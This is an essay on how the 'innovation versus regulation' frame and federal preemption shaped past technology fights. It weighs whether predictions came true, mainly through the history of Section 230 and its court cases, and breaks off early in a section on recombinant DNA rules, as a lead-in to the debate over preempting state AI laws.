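# Innovation versus Regulation: How Past Technology Fights Were Settled and What They Suggest about AI Preemption

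## The innovation-versus-regulation frame and federal preemption

People often frame public choices about new technology as "innovation versus regulation," a trade-off in which more rules mean less innovation and fewer rules mean more harm. Americans argued in these terms about the early internet, genetic engineering, drones and social media, and now do so about artificial intelligence. In the United States, the dispute is usually also about which level of government should write the rules. Federal law can displace state and local law. This is called preemption, and companies that sell nationwide often ask Congress for it.

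Congress has been considering whether to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for one national standard, "not fifty discordant ones" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations*). A bipartisan House proposal followed in June that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). People on both sides of earlier technology fights made predictions much like today's predictions about AI, and enough time has passed to check many of the earlier ones.

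### How the frame works

In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable in a text to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters singled out civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

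Describing the same facts differently can change people's opinions. Entman cited an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When the experimenters described the certain result as 200 people saved, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when they described it as 400 people dead.

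The innovation-versus-regulation frame merges separate questions about a new technology, such as who pays when it injures someone, who has to test it, whether testing comes before or after sale, and whether a city, a state or Congress decides. It treats the answers to all of them as positions on one scale, from free to restricted. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, gave an unusually clear version in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He posed "the permission question" of whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and release something new. Those who say yes follow the precautionary principle, under which developers must first show that an invention will do no harm. Thierer says no, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a rule.

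Real policies do not line up on that scale. Thierer himself recommends enforcing existing legal norms, especially through the common law, the judge-made rules under which injured people sue. So a country could let companies release anything they like and then make them pay heavily for every injury. Another country could require a license and shield the license holder from lawsuits. A single scale cannot rank the two by how free they are. Preemption raises the same difficulty, since Congress can replace fifty state laws with one strict federal law or with nothing at all.

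A frame also narrows the remedies people consider, even when they disagree sharply. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Entman observed, American leaders argued over whether to fight Iraq at once or try sanctions first, and the news barely mentioned negotiation. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports, found that the committees behind them also left out options. They treated AI as unavoidable and regulation as a way to reduce its risks, and they largely ignored the possibility of slowing or refusing adoption. Matthias Oschinski and Mina Narayanan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) object to the innovation-versus-regulation frame for a different reason. In their Newsweek essay, *Stop Asking Whether to Regulate AI* (2026), they argue that the more important question is what innovation is for and who benefits.

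The innovation-versus-regulation frame predates the debate over AI. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) places the dispute over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat traffic equally, in the same pattern of opposing fears. Nisbet and Scheufele, in *A typology of frames specific to science-related issues*, list social progress, economic competitiveness and "Pandora's box" among the recurring frames in science disputes. The innovation-versus-regulation frame sets the first two against the third.

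*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) offers some evidence on how much framing affects policy, using Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019. Of 1,477 messages from members of Congress, 417 dealt with AI's economic promise, 413 with its ethical and social effects, and 187 with competition between countries. Members of the public wrote about economic promise almost four times as often as about ethics. Their messages about AI in general and about its economic side predicted what members of Congress would write about next, but their messages about its ethics did not. Schiff calls this a correlation. People can also write about AI's economic promise without claiming that rules threaten it, so counts of these topics don't measure how common the innovation-versus-regulation frame is.

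Framing can also affect who decides an issue. In *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, a study of 25 years of newspaper coverage, Nisbet and Huge (2006) argue that technical framing tends to keep an issue inside regulatory agencies, where scientists and industry have the best access. Dramatic or moral framing tends to move it to Congress, where more groups get a hearing. Federal decisions of the late 1980s and early 1990s confined official debate on engineered crops to short-term health and environmental effects, which left no official place to raise economic or ethical concerns.

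### The predictions inside it

Without the scale, the innovation-versus-regulation frame is a collection of forecasts. Some are testable claims, meaning predictions made before the outcome and specific enough to check against it.

Opponents of regulation predict, first, higher costs and delay. Thierer predicts that a precautionary regime would lead to fewer services, lower-quality goods, higher prices, slower growth and a lower standard of living. Prices and the number of services can be measured. So can the standard of living, but it is hard to trace a change in it to one rule. Delay is the easiest effect to check if an agency records when companies apply and when it answers.

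They also predict that firms will leave and that foreign rivals will win. OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might leave the European Union if its regulations were too onerous. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri, a law professor, rejects the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". A firm's departure is easy to observe, but a loss to a rival is harder to establish because it depends on whether the contest is over sales, scientific papers, military use or the best model on a given day.

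The opponents' last prediction is that companies operating nationwide will face a patchwork, their word for differing state laws that a company must meet all at once. People sometimes state this prediction as a fact. *Fear of Proliferation*, Decker's 2013 essay on preemption cases, found judges striking down a state law partly because other states might copy it. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2012 about an Arizona immigration law, warning of what would follow if "every State" did the same. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, found the prospect "not so horrible and even less looming". States do sometimes copy one another. An appeals court decision that Decker cites counted more than 1,500 immigration bills in 2009, of which 222 became law, but that count doesn't show how many of the laws conflicted. A fair test of the patchwork claim would count the requirements that a company could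 not meet with a single product or procedure, and add up what it spent to meet the others.

Supporters of rules also make predictions, the most basic being that harm will follow without them. These predictions vary widely in precision. *The Digital Gorilla* quotes Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, as saying that a European proposal to loosen digital rules would "let loose unsafe AI systems". In the quoted remark, she does not specify what kind of harm she expects, how many people it would affect or by when.

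Supporters of regulation also predict that companies will fail to police themselves. Thierer disagrees, and holds that voluntary self-regulation and social pressure almost always work better than top-down rules. The test is whether a company or industry did what it promised and whether the harm fell.

Another prediction is that rules will come too late. Its best-known form is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, who wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted by Evgeny Morozov in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow, partly because companies and customers now depend on the product. A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, accepts the tension but finds the strong version too pessimistic.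 Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and the controls then largely caught up. The article adds that late regulation is tolerable only if the damage does not become irreversible in the meantime. Showing that a rule came too late therefore requires showing that it didn't work, not just that it came after the technology.

### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

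Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Its effect on a particular state law depends on the kind of federal act. A state might, for example, require makers of sidewalk delivery robots to run 60 days of supervised trials before selling a robot there.

- Congress sets a federal floor of 30 days. The state's 60-day law survives, because states may be stricter. A neighboring state that asks for only 10 days must accept 30.
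- Congress sets a federal ceiling of 30 days. The state can no longer demand 60, and a company that has run 30 days of trials may sell.
- Congress imposes a three-year moratorium on state robot rules and passes no rule of its own. The 60-day law stays in the statute book, but the state cannot enforce it, and for three years companies need run no trials at all. Then the law takes effect again, with three years' worth of untested robots already on the sidewalks.

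A moratorium is any ban for a stated period, whether on an activity or on making or enforcing rules about it. So the state could also ban the robots themselves for a year while it studied them.

Floors are the usual choice in environmental law. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption* gives the example of the Clean Air Act, under which California and Connecticut have adopted air standards stricter than the federal ones and no state may go below them. The legal scholar William Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that ceilings and floors differ in more than direction because most federal ceilings set a single standard. He therefore prefers the name "unitary federal choice". If the federal agency gets that standard wrong, or it goes out of date, no state is free to try another. Defenders of ceilings reply that they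 are meant to provide certainty, so that manufacturers can plan around one rule. Buzbee's concern and the manufacturers' concern about planning both seem strongest for technologies that change quickly.

Congress can preempt in plain words or by implication. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer that Congress's own research staff wrote for its members, calls it express preemption when the federal statute or regulation states that it displaces state law. Conflict preemption needs no such statement. It applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to do. The Supreme Court's illustration of impossibility is a federal law against selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state law against selling them with less than 8 percent. No avocado is legal under both. (There is also field preemption,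 in which federal regulation fills a subject so completely that even compatible state rules must go. Nuclear safety is an example.)

The outcome of the obstacle test is harder to predict. A robot maker can satisfy a 30-day federal testing rule and a 60-day state one by running trials for 60 days, so impossibility does not arise. If the federal statute is silent on state law, a court has to decide whether Congress meant 30 days as a minimum or as a considered balance that more testing would upset. Two car-safety cases show how fine this distinction can be. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice among safety devices to hold down costs and let the public get used to airbags. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), regulators had also given carmakers a choice, this time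 between types of rear seat belt, but the Court let the lawsuit proceed because that choice was not a significant federal aim. The Court found preemption in *Geier* even though the statute had an express preemption clause that did not cover the claim, so such a clause does not always mark the limit of what a statute displaces.

### How to judge an old prediction

A prediction can be judged only if it has a date, so that a failed forecast can't be put off until next year, and a measure, so that both sides can't claim the same figures. OpenAI's warning about 2030 has a date, but it doesn't specify what China would overtake the United States in, and read literally, it concerns only what the Chinese Communist Party wants. The choice of date can also bias the result, because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and concrete, while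 its harms tend to be delayed and diffuse. A check after two years will therefore tend to favor the people who said there was nothing to fear.

A prediction can receive one of four verdicts. Suppose the robot makers predict that the 60-day trial will halve the number of models on sale in the state within two years, and the state next door requires no trial. If the number halves in the first state and holds steady in the second, the prediction is *borne out*. If it drops by a fifth in the first state only, the prediction is *partly borne out*, because the makers were right about the direction but not the size. If it does not drop in the first state, or drops just as far next door, the prediction is *not borne out*. If every state brought in the trial on the same day, there would be no state without it for comparison, so a drop would leave the prediction *undecidable*.

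That last verdict comes up often because we don't know what would have happened if policymakers had chosen a different rule. We can still reject some claims without knowing this. If an industry said that a rule would destroy it and the industry still exists under that rule, the claim was wrong. But if it said only that the rule would slow it down, its growth since then doesn't show whether it was right, because it might have grown faster without the rule. Predictions by supporters of rules can be just as hard to test. When they predict a disaster, get their rule, and no disaster follows, either the rule worked or there was never much danger.

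Borrowing from the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat, Thierer warns that the benefits a rule prevents are "unseen". His own example shows how hard they are to measure. He writes that commercial use of the internet was off limits until 1989 and that online activity boomed once the network opened to business in the early 1990s. He takes the boom as evidence of what the ban had prevented. He may be right, but the web and cheap home computers spread in those same years, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effect from that of lifting the ban. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* summarizes the law professor Anu Bradford's argument that Europe's lag in technology is due to its capital markets and other causes apart from digital regulation.

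The best remedy is a natural experiment, a change in law that affects some firms, places or periods but not other, similar ones. The example of the two robot states is an invented natural experiment. Real ones are uncommon, and a federal rule that applies everywhere removes the easiest comparison, the one between states.

### Four fights, and why these four

The early internet, biotechnology, drones and social media are useful test cases because they are well known and people on both sides recorded what they expected. But choosing well-known cases biases the sample. All four technologies survived and spread, while an invention that a rule stopped in its first year would have left no famous fight behind. The record therefore probably makes predictions that rules would ruin a technology look less accurate than they are. It may also understate the case for rules, since an inexpensive early rule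 that prevented an injury would be forgotten too. Collingridge's choice of cases seems to have skewed his own conclusion. He worked mainly from nuclear power and pollution in the 1960s and 1970s, and the following decades turned out better than his dilemma implied. Four cases are also too few to estimate how often either side is right.

| Fight | Years | What opponents of rules feared | What supporters of rules feared | What settled it |
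|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early internet | 1995–1996 | Lawsuits over users' posts would cripple online services | Indecent material would reach children; people would have no remedy for defamation | A federal exemption from liability for users' content |
| Biotechnology | From 1974 (laboratory work); from the 1980s (crops) | Research would slow or move elsewhere | Engineered organisms would escape; new foods would cause illness or environmental damage | Federal guidelines and city ordinances for laboratories; government review of crops, stricter in Europe |
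| Drones | 2007–2016 | A new industry would grow up abroad | Collisions with aircraft, injuries on the ground, loss of privacy | A general ban on commercial flight, then exemptions, then a federal rule |
| Social media | 2010s to the present | Limits on speech; costs that only the largest firms could bear | Harm to children's mental health, loss of privacy | No general federal statute; lawsuits, state laws and age limits, still in progress |

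## Early internet: exempting online services from liability for users' content

Many Americans first went online through commercial services such as CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online (AOL), which sold dial-up access and ran bulletin boards where subscribers could post messages. When a subscriber posted a damaging lie about someone, it was unclear whether the service was liable. Rulings by two New York courts together gave services a reason not to review what users posted. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which exempts online services from most lawsuits over their users' content. Section 230 also displaces state law, so the fight over it was partly about preemption, though few people noticed at the time.

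### Cubby and Stratton Oakmont

Defamation law traditionally held anyone who repeated a false and damaging statement as liable as the person who first made it. Judges had been relaxing that rule for decades before the internet. Dickinson's history of the case law, *Section 230* (2025), traces the change to the telegraph, which let local newspapers print stories from wire services such as the Associated Press without checking them. In 1933 a Florida court declined to hold a newspaper liable for such a story, reasoning that no paper could vouch for every item and still publish promptly. Courts later extended the protection to radio and television. A company that only carried other people's words, such as a newsstand, became liable only if it was at fault, usually because it knew or had reason to know about the falsehood.

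In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court applied this rule online. CompuServe carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter that it licensed from an outside company and did not review before publication. Rumorville called a competitor, Skuttlebut, a "start-up scam," and Skuttlebut's developer sued both CompuServe and the newsletter's author. The judge compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand and rejected the claim against it because it neither knew nor had reason to know about the statements.

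*Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) reached the opposite result. A user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused Stratton Oakmont, a securities firm, of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and had content guidelines, software that screened out obscenity, and staff who could delete messages. A New York state trial judge concluded that this made Prodigy a publisher, responsible for every message on its boards, including those nobody at the company had read, even though it received more than 60,000 messages a day.

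The decision gave services a reason to stop moderating. The judge, Stuart Ain, had considered that objection. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* (Rozenshtein 2024) points out that he expected a family-friendly service to attract enough extra business to outweigh the extra legal risk. Congress overturned his decision within nine months, so there is no way to know whether he was right.

The accusation against Stratton Oakmont was also well founded. A court later convicted its founder, Jordan Belfort, of securities fraud, so a more cautious service would have deleted a useful warning to investors. Prodigy settled before the conviction. The Ethical Spectacle reports that the company apologized in writing and said no money had changed hands, but Cox, one of the law's two sponsors, says in his retrospective *Section 230* that it paid "a substantial figure."

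### How an amendment became Section 230

When the Prodigy ruling came out, Congress was already arguing about online pornography. Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, wanted to make it a crime to put "indecent" material where anyone under 18 could see it. He showed colleagues a "blue book" of pictures collected from the web. On June 14, 1995, the Senate, where more than half the members had no email address, adopted his proposal by 84 votes to 16.

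Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, offered an alternative two weeks later. They wanted to let services moderate content without taking on the liability Prodigy had faced, and to leave the rest to parents with filtering software. Their proposal reached the House floor on August 4 as an amendment to a much larger telecommunications bill. According to the Congressional Record (1995), no member claimed the ten minutes set aside for opponents, so Wyden took them. By Cox's account, the House adopted the amendment by 420 votes to 4. The Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995), an unofficial transcript, lists 421 votes in favor.

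Cox calls the vote a "resounding rebuke" to Exon and writes that the House passed its bill without Exon's proposal. But an online alert from the same day, *House Adopts Exon-Like Speech Crimes, Also Adopts Cox/Wyden Amendment* (1995), describes another amendment to the same bill that made it a crime even to "receive" prohibited material by computer. Many members presumably voted for both approaches that day.

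House and Senate negotiators then put both the Exon and Cox-Wyden proposals into the final law. Cox says this was because 84 senators had voted on television against pornography and nobody wanted to make them take it back, but Rozenshtein considers the reasons unclear. The negotiators' report gave Section 230 half a page, almost all of it about protecting services that restrict objectionable material, and listed overturning *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the section's purposes.

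President Clinton signed the law on February 8, 1996. Internet executives were too afraid of going to prison under Exon's half of the law to enjoy their companies' exemption. In Techdirt's *Reflections On Section 230's Past, Present, And Future On Its 30th Anniversary* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman recalls no celebrations. Google and Facebook did not yet exist, but AOL did, and Goldman credits it with a key role, since the statute borrows the company's peculiar jargon. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules under the First Amendment, leaving the exemption in force without the criminal penalties that Congress had passed alongside it.

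### What the law does

Most of the law's effect comes from three subsections. Suppose a diner writes on a review site that a restaurant has rats, and the restaurant can prove it doesn't.

Under subsection (c)(1), nobody may treat the site as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The restaurant can sue the diner but not the site. The site loses this protection if its own staff wrote the review or helped create it, because the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing material as a provider of that material.

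Subsection (c)(2), the part that most directly addresses *Stratton Oakmont*, applies if the site deletes the review instead. The diner cannot win damages for the deletion as long as the site acted in good faith and considered the material obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable."

Under subsection (e)(3), states may enforce any law consistent with Section 230, but nobody can bring a claim or impose liability under a state or local law that conflicts with it. For example, a state may let a restaurant sue a diner over an online review, but as courts have read the statute, it may not hold the site liable for leaving the review up, even after a complaint. The exemption does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law, including copyright.

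Congress barred states from holding online services liable for their users' content, and it did not replace the state duties it removed with a federal duty of care. In preemption terms, it set a ceiling of zero on that liability, and unlike a moratorium, the ceiling has no end date.

The amendment that the House debated in August 1995 left consistent state laws alone but had no sentence displacing inconsistent ones. Negotiators added that sentence later, so the members who spoke on the floor never discussed it. Cox has since given two reasons for it. The internet breaks a message into packets that may cross several states even when the recipient is nearby, so complying with fifty liability rules would become "oppressive." A state could also have undone the federal policy by writing platform liability into its criminal code. This is an early form of the patchwork argument. In 1995, however,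 members complained about a conflict between two courts in the same state.

### What each side predicted

House members said more about children than about growth. Wyden brought boxes of filtering software to the floor and predicted that the market would give parents the tools they needed while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting and telephones, was still writing rules. Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, argued that services would police their boards once doing so no longer exposed them to lawsuits. An Orange County Register (1995) editorial predicted that the market would provide better filters and warned that Exon's amendment would give the government a chance to "stifle innovation."

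Cox predicted that FCC regulation would "freeze or at least slow down technology" and threaten the internet's future. The amendment therefore included a clause denying the FCC any authority over the internet. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, supported the amendment but had reservations about the clause, because telephone and cable networks might one day merge with the internet and Congress might want to look at them again. The final law left the clause out.

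Exon's supporters feared that indecent material would reach children, and it already had, as his blue book was meant to show. We cannot know whether his criminal penalties would have kept much of it away, because courts blocked them almost at once. Cox argues that the penalties would have pushed the sources offshore.

In the House debate, almost no one spoke for people who might be libeled, and members described Prodigy as the injured party. The case for those people came from Kenneth Zeran of Seattle, whose story is told in the appeals court opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VII*. On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts with jokes about the attack, and told buyers to ask for "Ken" at Zeran's home number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement, and he could not change his number because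 he ran his business from it. AOL promised to remove the message but refused to post a retraction, and new advertisements appeared over the next four days. By April 30 he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes, and a radio announcer in Oklahoma City then read the message on the air.

Zeran sued AOL in April 1996, two months after Section 230 took effect. He argued that the law protected AOL only as a publisher, and that AOL was still liable for libels it knew about, as newsstands and bookshops had always been. AOL knew about the libels against him because he had telephoned repeatedly.

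The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled against him in November 1997. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that a distributor is one kind of publisher and so shares the exemption. He also predicted that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services would face an "impossible burden" of investigating each one. They would find it safer to delete any message that drew a complaint, libelous or not, so anyone who disliked a message could get it removed just by complaining. They would also stop screening their boards, because screening might give them knowledge that plaintiffs could use.

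Those are predictions about how companies behave, and the court had no evidence on them because it decided the case on the pleadings, before either side had to prove anything.

Wilkinson also reassured victims that the person who posted a libel would not "escape accountability," since Section 230 protected only the intermediary. But the poster in Zeran's own case did escape accountability. Zeran never sued that person, and he blamed AOL for keeping such poor records that nobody could identify the account's owner. The court replied that AOL's record-keeping was not an issue in the appeal.

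### How courts widened the exemption

Judges could have read Section 230 more narrowly. Dickinson describes how they extended it in three steps, largely because they wanted new internet technology to thrive. He considers each reading questionable but defensible from the text.

Courts first decided that a service didn't have to moderate content to be exempt. Cox and Wyden's August 1995 draft had put the publisher rule and the protection for removing material in a single paragraph under the heading "Good Samaritan." The final law split them into (c)(1) and (c)(2). Courts could still have read the two together and given the broad protection only to services that tried to screen offensive material. Instead, they applied (c)(1) on its own. Judge Frank Easterbrook observed that this reading leaves companies "indifferent to the content of information they host or transmit."

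*Zeran* then extended the exemption to services that know about unlawful material and leave it up. That ruling moved American law away from the older rule for newsstands and broadcasters, and from *Cubby*, under which CompuServe would probably have had to act once someone told it about the newsletter.

Finally, courts applied the exemption to claims that had little to do with publishing. In *Doe v. Backpage.com* (2016), three girls whom traffickers had advertised on a classified site accused the company of designing its "Escorts" section to help traffickers, including by stripping identifying data from photographs and taking down advertisements that police had posted in sting operations. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the traffickers, not Backpage, had written the advertisements. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), relatives of people killed in terrorist attacks argued that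 Facebook's software had recommended Hamas material to the attackers, and they also lost. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed in part. He compared the software to an acquaintance who reads your work and sends you a link to another author you would get along with, and wrote that such a person might be called a matchmaker but hardly a publisher.

Critics think Congress never intended any of this. Citron and Wittes (2019), in *The Internet Will Not Break*, argue that lawmakers believed they were writing a safe harbor (protection that a company keeps only if it meets stated conditions) for services that policed themselves. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critique of the appeals court's ruling, accuses Wilkinson of finding a broad free-speech purpose in a law meant to encourage screening. Cox and Wyden have said that he got it right. Their view carries some weight, but they were two members out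 of 535, and Congress passed their proposal together with Exon's. The safest conclusion seems to be Rozenshtein's, that the statute had several conflicting purposes and its text doesn't settle which should take priority.

The Supreme Court has never ruled on what the exemption covers. It considered the question in 2023 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about recommended videos, but decided the case on other grounds.

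The prediction that some victims would have no remedy was correct, at least for those whose attackers are anonymous, out of reach or unable to pay. Zeran and the girls in the Backpage case are examples. Citron and Wittes add the victims of two other services that were immune, a site that published revenge pornography and a chat service that paired young people with predators. It is hard to tell how many such victims there are, because courts dismiss these cases before anyone establishes the facts, and some of the plaintiffs would have lost even without the immunity. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held, without relying on Section 230, that failing to remove enough terrorist material did not amount to helping with an attack.

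The prediction about filtering is *partly borne out*. Services now remove enormous amounts of material they could lawfully leave up, and Section 230 stops users from suing over those decisions. But courts read the law as giving the same protection to sites that remove nothing, and Dickinson finds that it does almost nothing to reward screening. Wyden pictured parents guarding the family computer with store-bought software, but that has not satisfied lawmakers, who are now passing laws that require sites to check visitors' ages.

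### Did the exemption make the internet grow?

When the Fourth Circuit decided *Zeran*, about 40 million people worldwide used the internet. Billions now do, and much of what they read and watch comes from other users. The internet flourished under Section 230, so that part of the prediction was right, but it is much harder to establish that Section 230 was the cause.

Anupam Chander's *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) makes the strongest case that exempting online services from liability helped American internet companies succeed. Chander, a law professor, argues that American lawmakers and judges gave these companies unusual freedom from liability in the late 1990s, while stricter copyright and privacy rules held back start-ups in Europe and Asia. American companies did come to dominate services built on users' content, but that outcome also fits Anu Bradford's explanation of Europe's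 lag, which emphasizes Europe's capital markets.

Section 230 can't explain much of the growth of online services before the *Zeran* decisions of 1997, because until then, Goldman writes in Techdirt, companies could not tell how far it reached. In Section 230 itself, Congress found that online services had already "flourished" with little regulation. Amazon sold its first book in July 1995 and AuctionWeb, later eBay, made its first sale that September, when *Stratton Oakmont* was the latest ruling on liability for users' content. Section 230 could well have mattered more for the later wave of sites where people mainly talk to one another, which Goldman credits it with helping to start. But internet connections also became cheaper in those years, and in 1998 Congress suspended new state taxes on internet access.

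It is also unclear what judges would have done without the statute. A single trial judge decided *Stratton Oakmont*, and other courts did not have to follow it. Courts had already relaxed defamation law for the telegraph, radio and television. Dickinson cites a law review note by Julio Sharp-Wasserman (2018), who speculates that courts would have reached similar results under defamation law without the statute. If he is right, the exemption brought certainty sooner but changed the eventual outcome less than its admirers believe.

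In 2017 the consulting firm NERA estimated the jobs and output that the United States would lose if lawmakers weakened liability protections for internet companies. That is a forecast about a law Congress has not passed, so it isn't evidence of what Section 230 achieved. Any such estimate also depends on assumptions about how companies would respond to new liability, which is what the two sides disagree about. No one can prove or disprove the claim that growth depended on the exemption.

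Copyright offers a better comparison. Section 230 does not cover it, so from 1996 to 1998 no federal statute protected services from claims that their users were copying films, songs or photographs. Moderating could increase a service's legal risk, because a plaintiff could cite it as proof that the service controlled what it hosted. Congress gave services a conditional safe harbor in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. When a copyright owner notifies a service of an unauthorized copy, the service keeps its protection if it takes the copy down.

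This copyright rule is close to the one Zeran wanted for libel, which Wilkinson thought would place an "impossible burden" on services. Services that host pictures, music and video have operated under a version of it since 1998, and many have grown very large. As a general statement about notices, Wilkinson's prediction has not been borne out. It might still hold for defamation, because a service can compare an uploaded song with the original but usually can't check whether a claim that a restaurant has rats is true. The copyright rule's survival also doesn't refute Wilkinson's other prediction, that services would delete lawful material to be safe.

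Defenders of Section 230 read the copyright record differently. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, cites a 2019 study by Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, which found that about 28 percent of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with slightly under 8 percent of digital music start-ups, which work under the copyright rules. But the two businesses differ in other ways. A music service needs licenses from record companies to offer the songs most people want, whatever the rule on users' uploads. Social media companies are also subject to the copyright rules when their users post other people's work.

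Cato's argument about small companies is stronger. According to Engine, an organization that supports start-ups, getting a lawsuit dismissed at the outset usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, and sometimes as much as $80,000. If the case goes on to the exchange of evidence and a trial, it can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A company with 50,000 employees can pay its lawyers, but one with five might settle a case it would have won.

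The effect on services therefore depends largely on what condition Congress attaches to the protection. If a service had to take "reasonable" steps to keep it, a judge would often need evidence about what the service had done, and the cheap early dismissal would disappear. Under a notice rule, the judge may need little more than the dates of the complaint and the removal. Small services would still have to read the complaints, and would have less money than Google to contest bad ones. The claim that small sites gain most from the exemption is *partly borne out*. They probably do gain most relative to their budgets, but the largest services must save far more in dollars because they host far more material that someone could sue over. Nobody has shown how many small sites owe their existence to the law.

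### What happened when Congress narrowed it

After the Backpage ruling, Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which took effect in 2018. It removed the exemption for services that facilitate sex trafficking and let victims sue them. Supporters expected it to protect victims. Opponents of changing Section 230 warn that narrowing it leads services to delete lawful speech. Cox, writing after FOSTA, goes much further, foreseeing a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences" if anyone upends Section 230.

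FOSTA did not noticeably harm the internet as a whole, so experience does not support the literal claim that any narrowing of Section 230 would wreck it. But FOSTA dealt with one subject, and most services could comply by avoiding it. We can infer little from it about what would happen if Congress repealed Section 230 and left services liable for libel, harassment and bad medical advice all at once.

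The more modest prediction, that services would remove lawful material, was more accurate. According to Cato, platforms reacted by removing sex education, information about legal sexual activity, and conversations in which sex workers warned one another about dangerous clients. Some sites about sex closed. Cato opposes narrowing Section 230 and gives no totals, so the scale of the removals is uncertain. These removals still fit Wilkinson's reasoning that a service gains little by keeping a borderline post and could lose a great deal.

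FOSTA may have put some sex workers in more danger if they lost the means to warn each other. That effect would be difficult to separate from the loss of Backpage, which federal authorities shut down under older criminal laws. Closing a site also does not necessarily end the trade on it. Craigslist shut its "Adult Services" section in 2010 over concerns about trafficking, when Section 230 protected it. The girls who sued Backpage alleged that the company then built up its own adult section to attract that business.

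Cato reports that prosecutors have rarely used FOSTA and that no victim has so far used it successfully to hold a platform liable. The law may have deterred some sites from carrying such advertisements, but a count of cases would not show that. It also took effect in every state at once, so there are no states without it to compare. The claim by FOSTA's supporters, read as a prediction that victims would win in court, is *not borne out*. Whether the law reduced trafficking is *undecidable*.

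Both sides can cite the outcome of the Backpage case. A jury convicted the site's owners of money laundering in 2023 under laws that predated FOSTA, and courts later ruled that Backpage had lost its exemption by rewriting advertisements. Cato concludes that FOSTA was unnecessary. But the girls who had sued before those rulings lost, and the convictions came seven years after their case.

In 2025 Congress began another test with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires services to remove intimate images after a complaint and apparently overrides Section 230 to do it. Meanwhile plaintiffs are getting around the exemption by suing over how companies design their products. Goldman expects these changes, together with the new age-verification laws, to be disastrous. He warns readers not to assume that in five or ten years (2031 or 2036) the internet will bear "any resemblance" to what they love about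 it today, but he doesn't say how to measure that.

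## Recombinant DNA: city ordinances built on federal guidelines

Congress preempted state law on users' content in 1996 with almost no discussion. Two decades earlier, it had debated at length whether to preempt city rules on genetic research, but passed no law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, kept its unusually strict rules, and a biotechnology industry developed under them. The city is therefore a good test of the claim that local rules drive industry away.

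Scientists splice genes by cutting DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary instructions, and joining pieces from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. They then put this DNA into a cell, usually a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides and may also produce the substance the added gene codes for, such as human insulin.

### A voluntary pause, then federal guidelines

Scientists in the field raised the alarm themselves. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumor virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), her instructor feared that *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, could spread a cancer-causing gene through the population, so he contacted her supervisor, Paul Berg, and insisted that the work stop. Mertz gave up the experiment.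 In 1973 another of Berg's students, working with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, got bacteria to copy animal DNA, which increased both worry and commercial interest.

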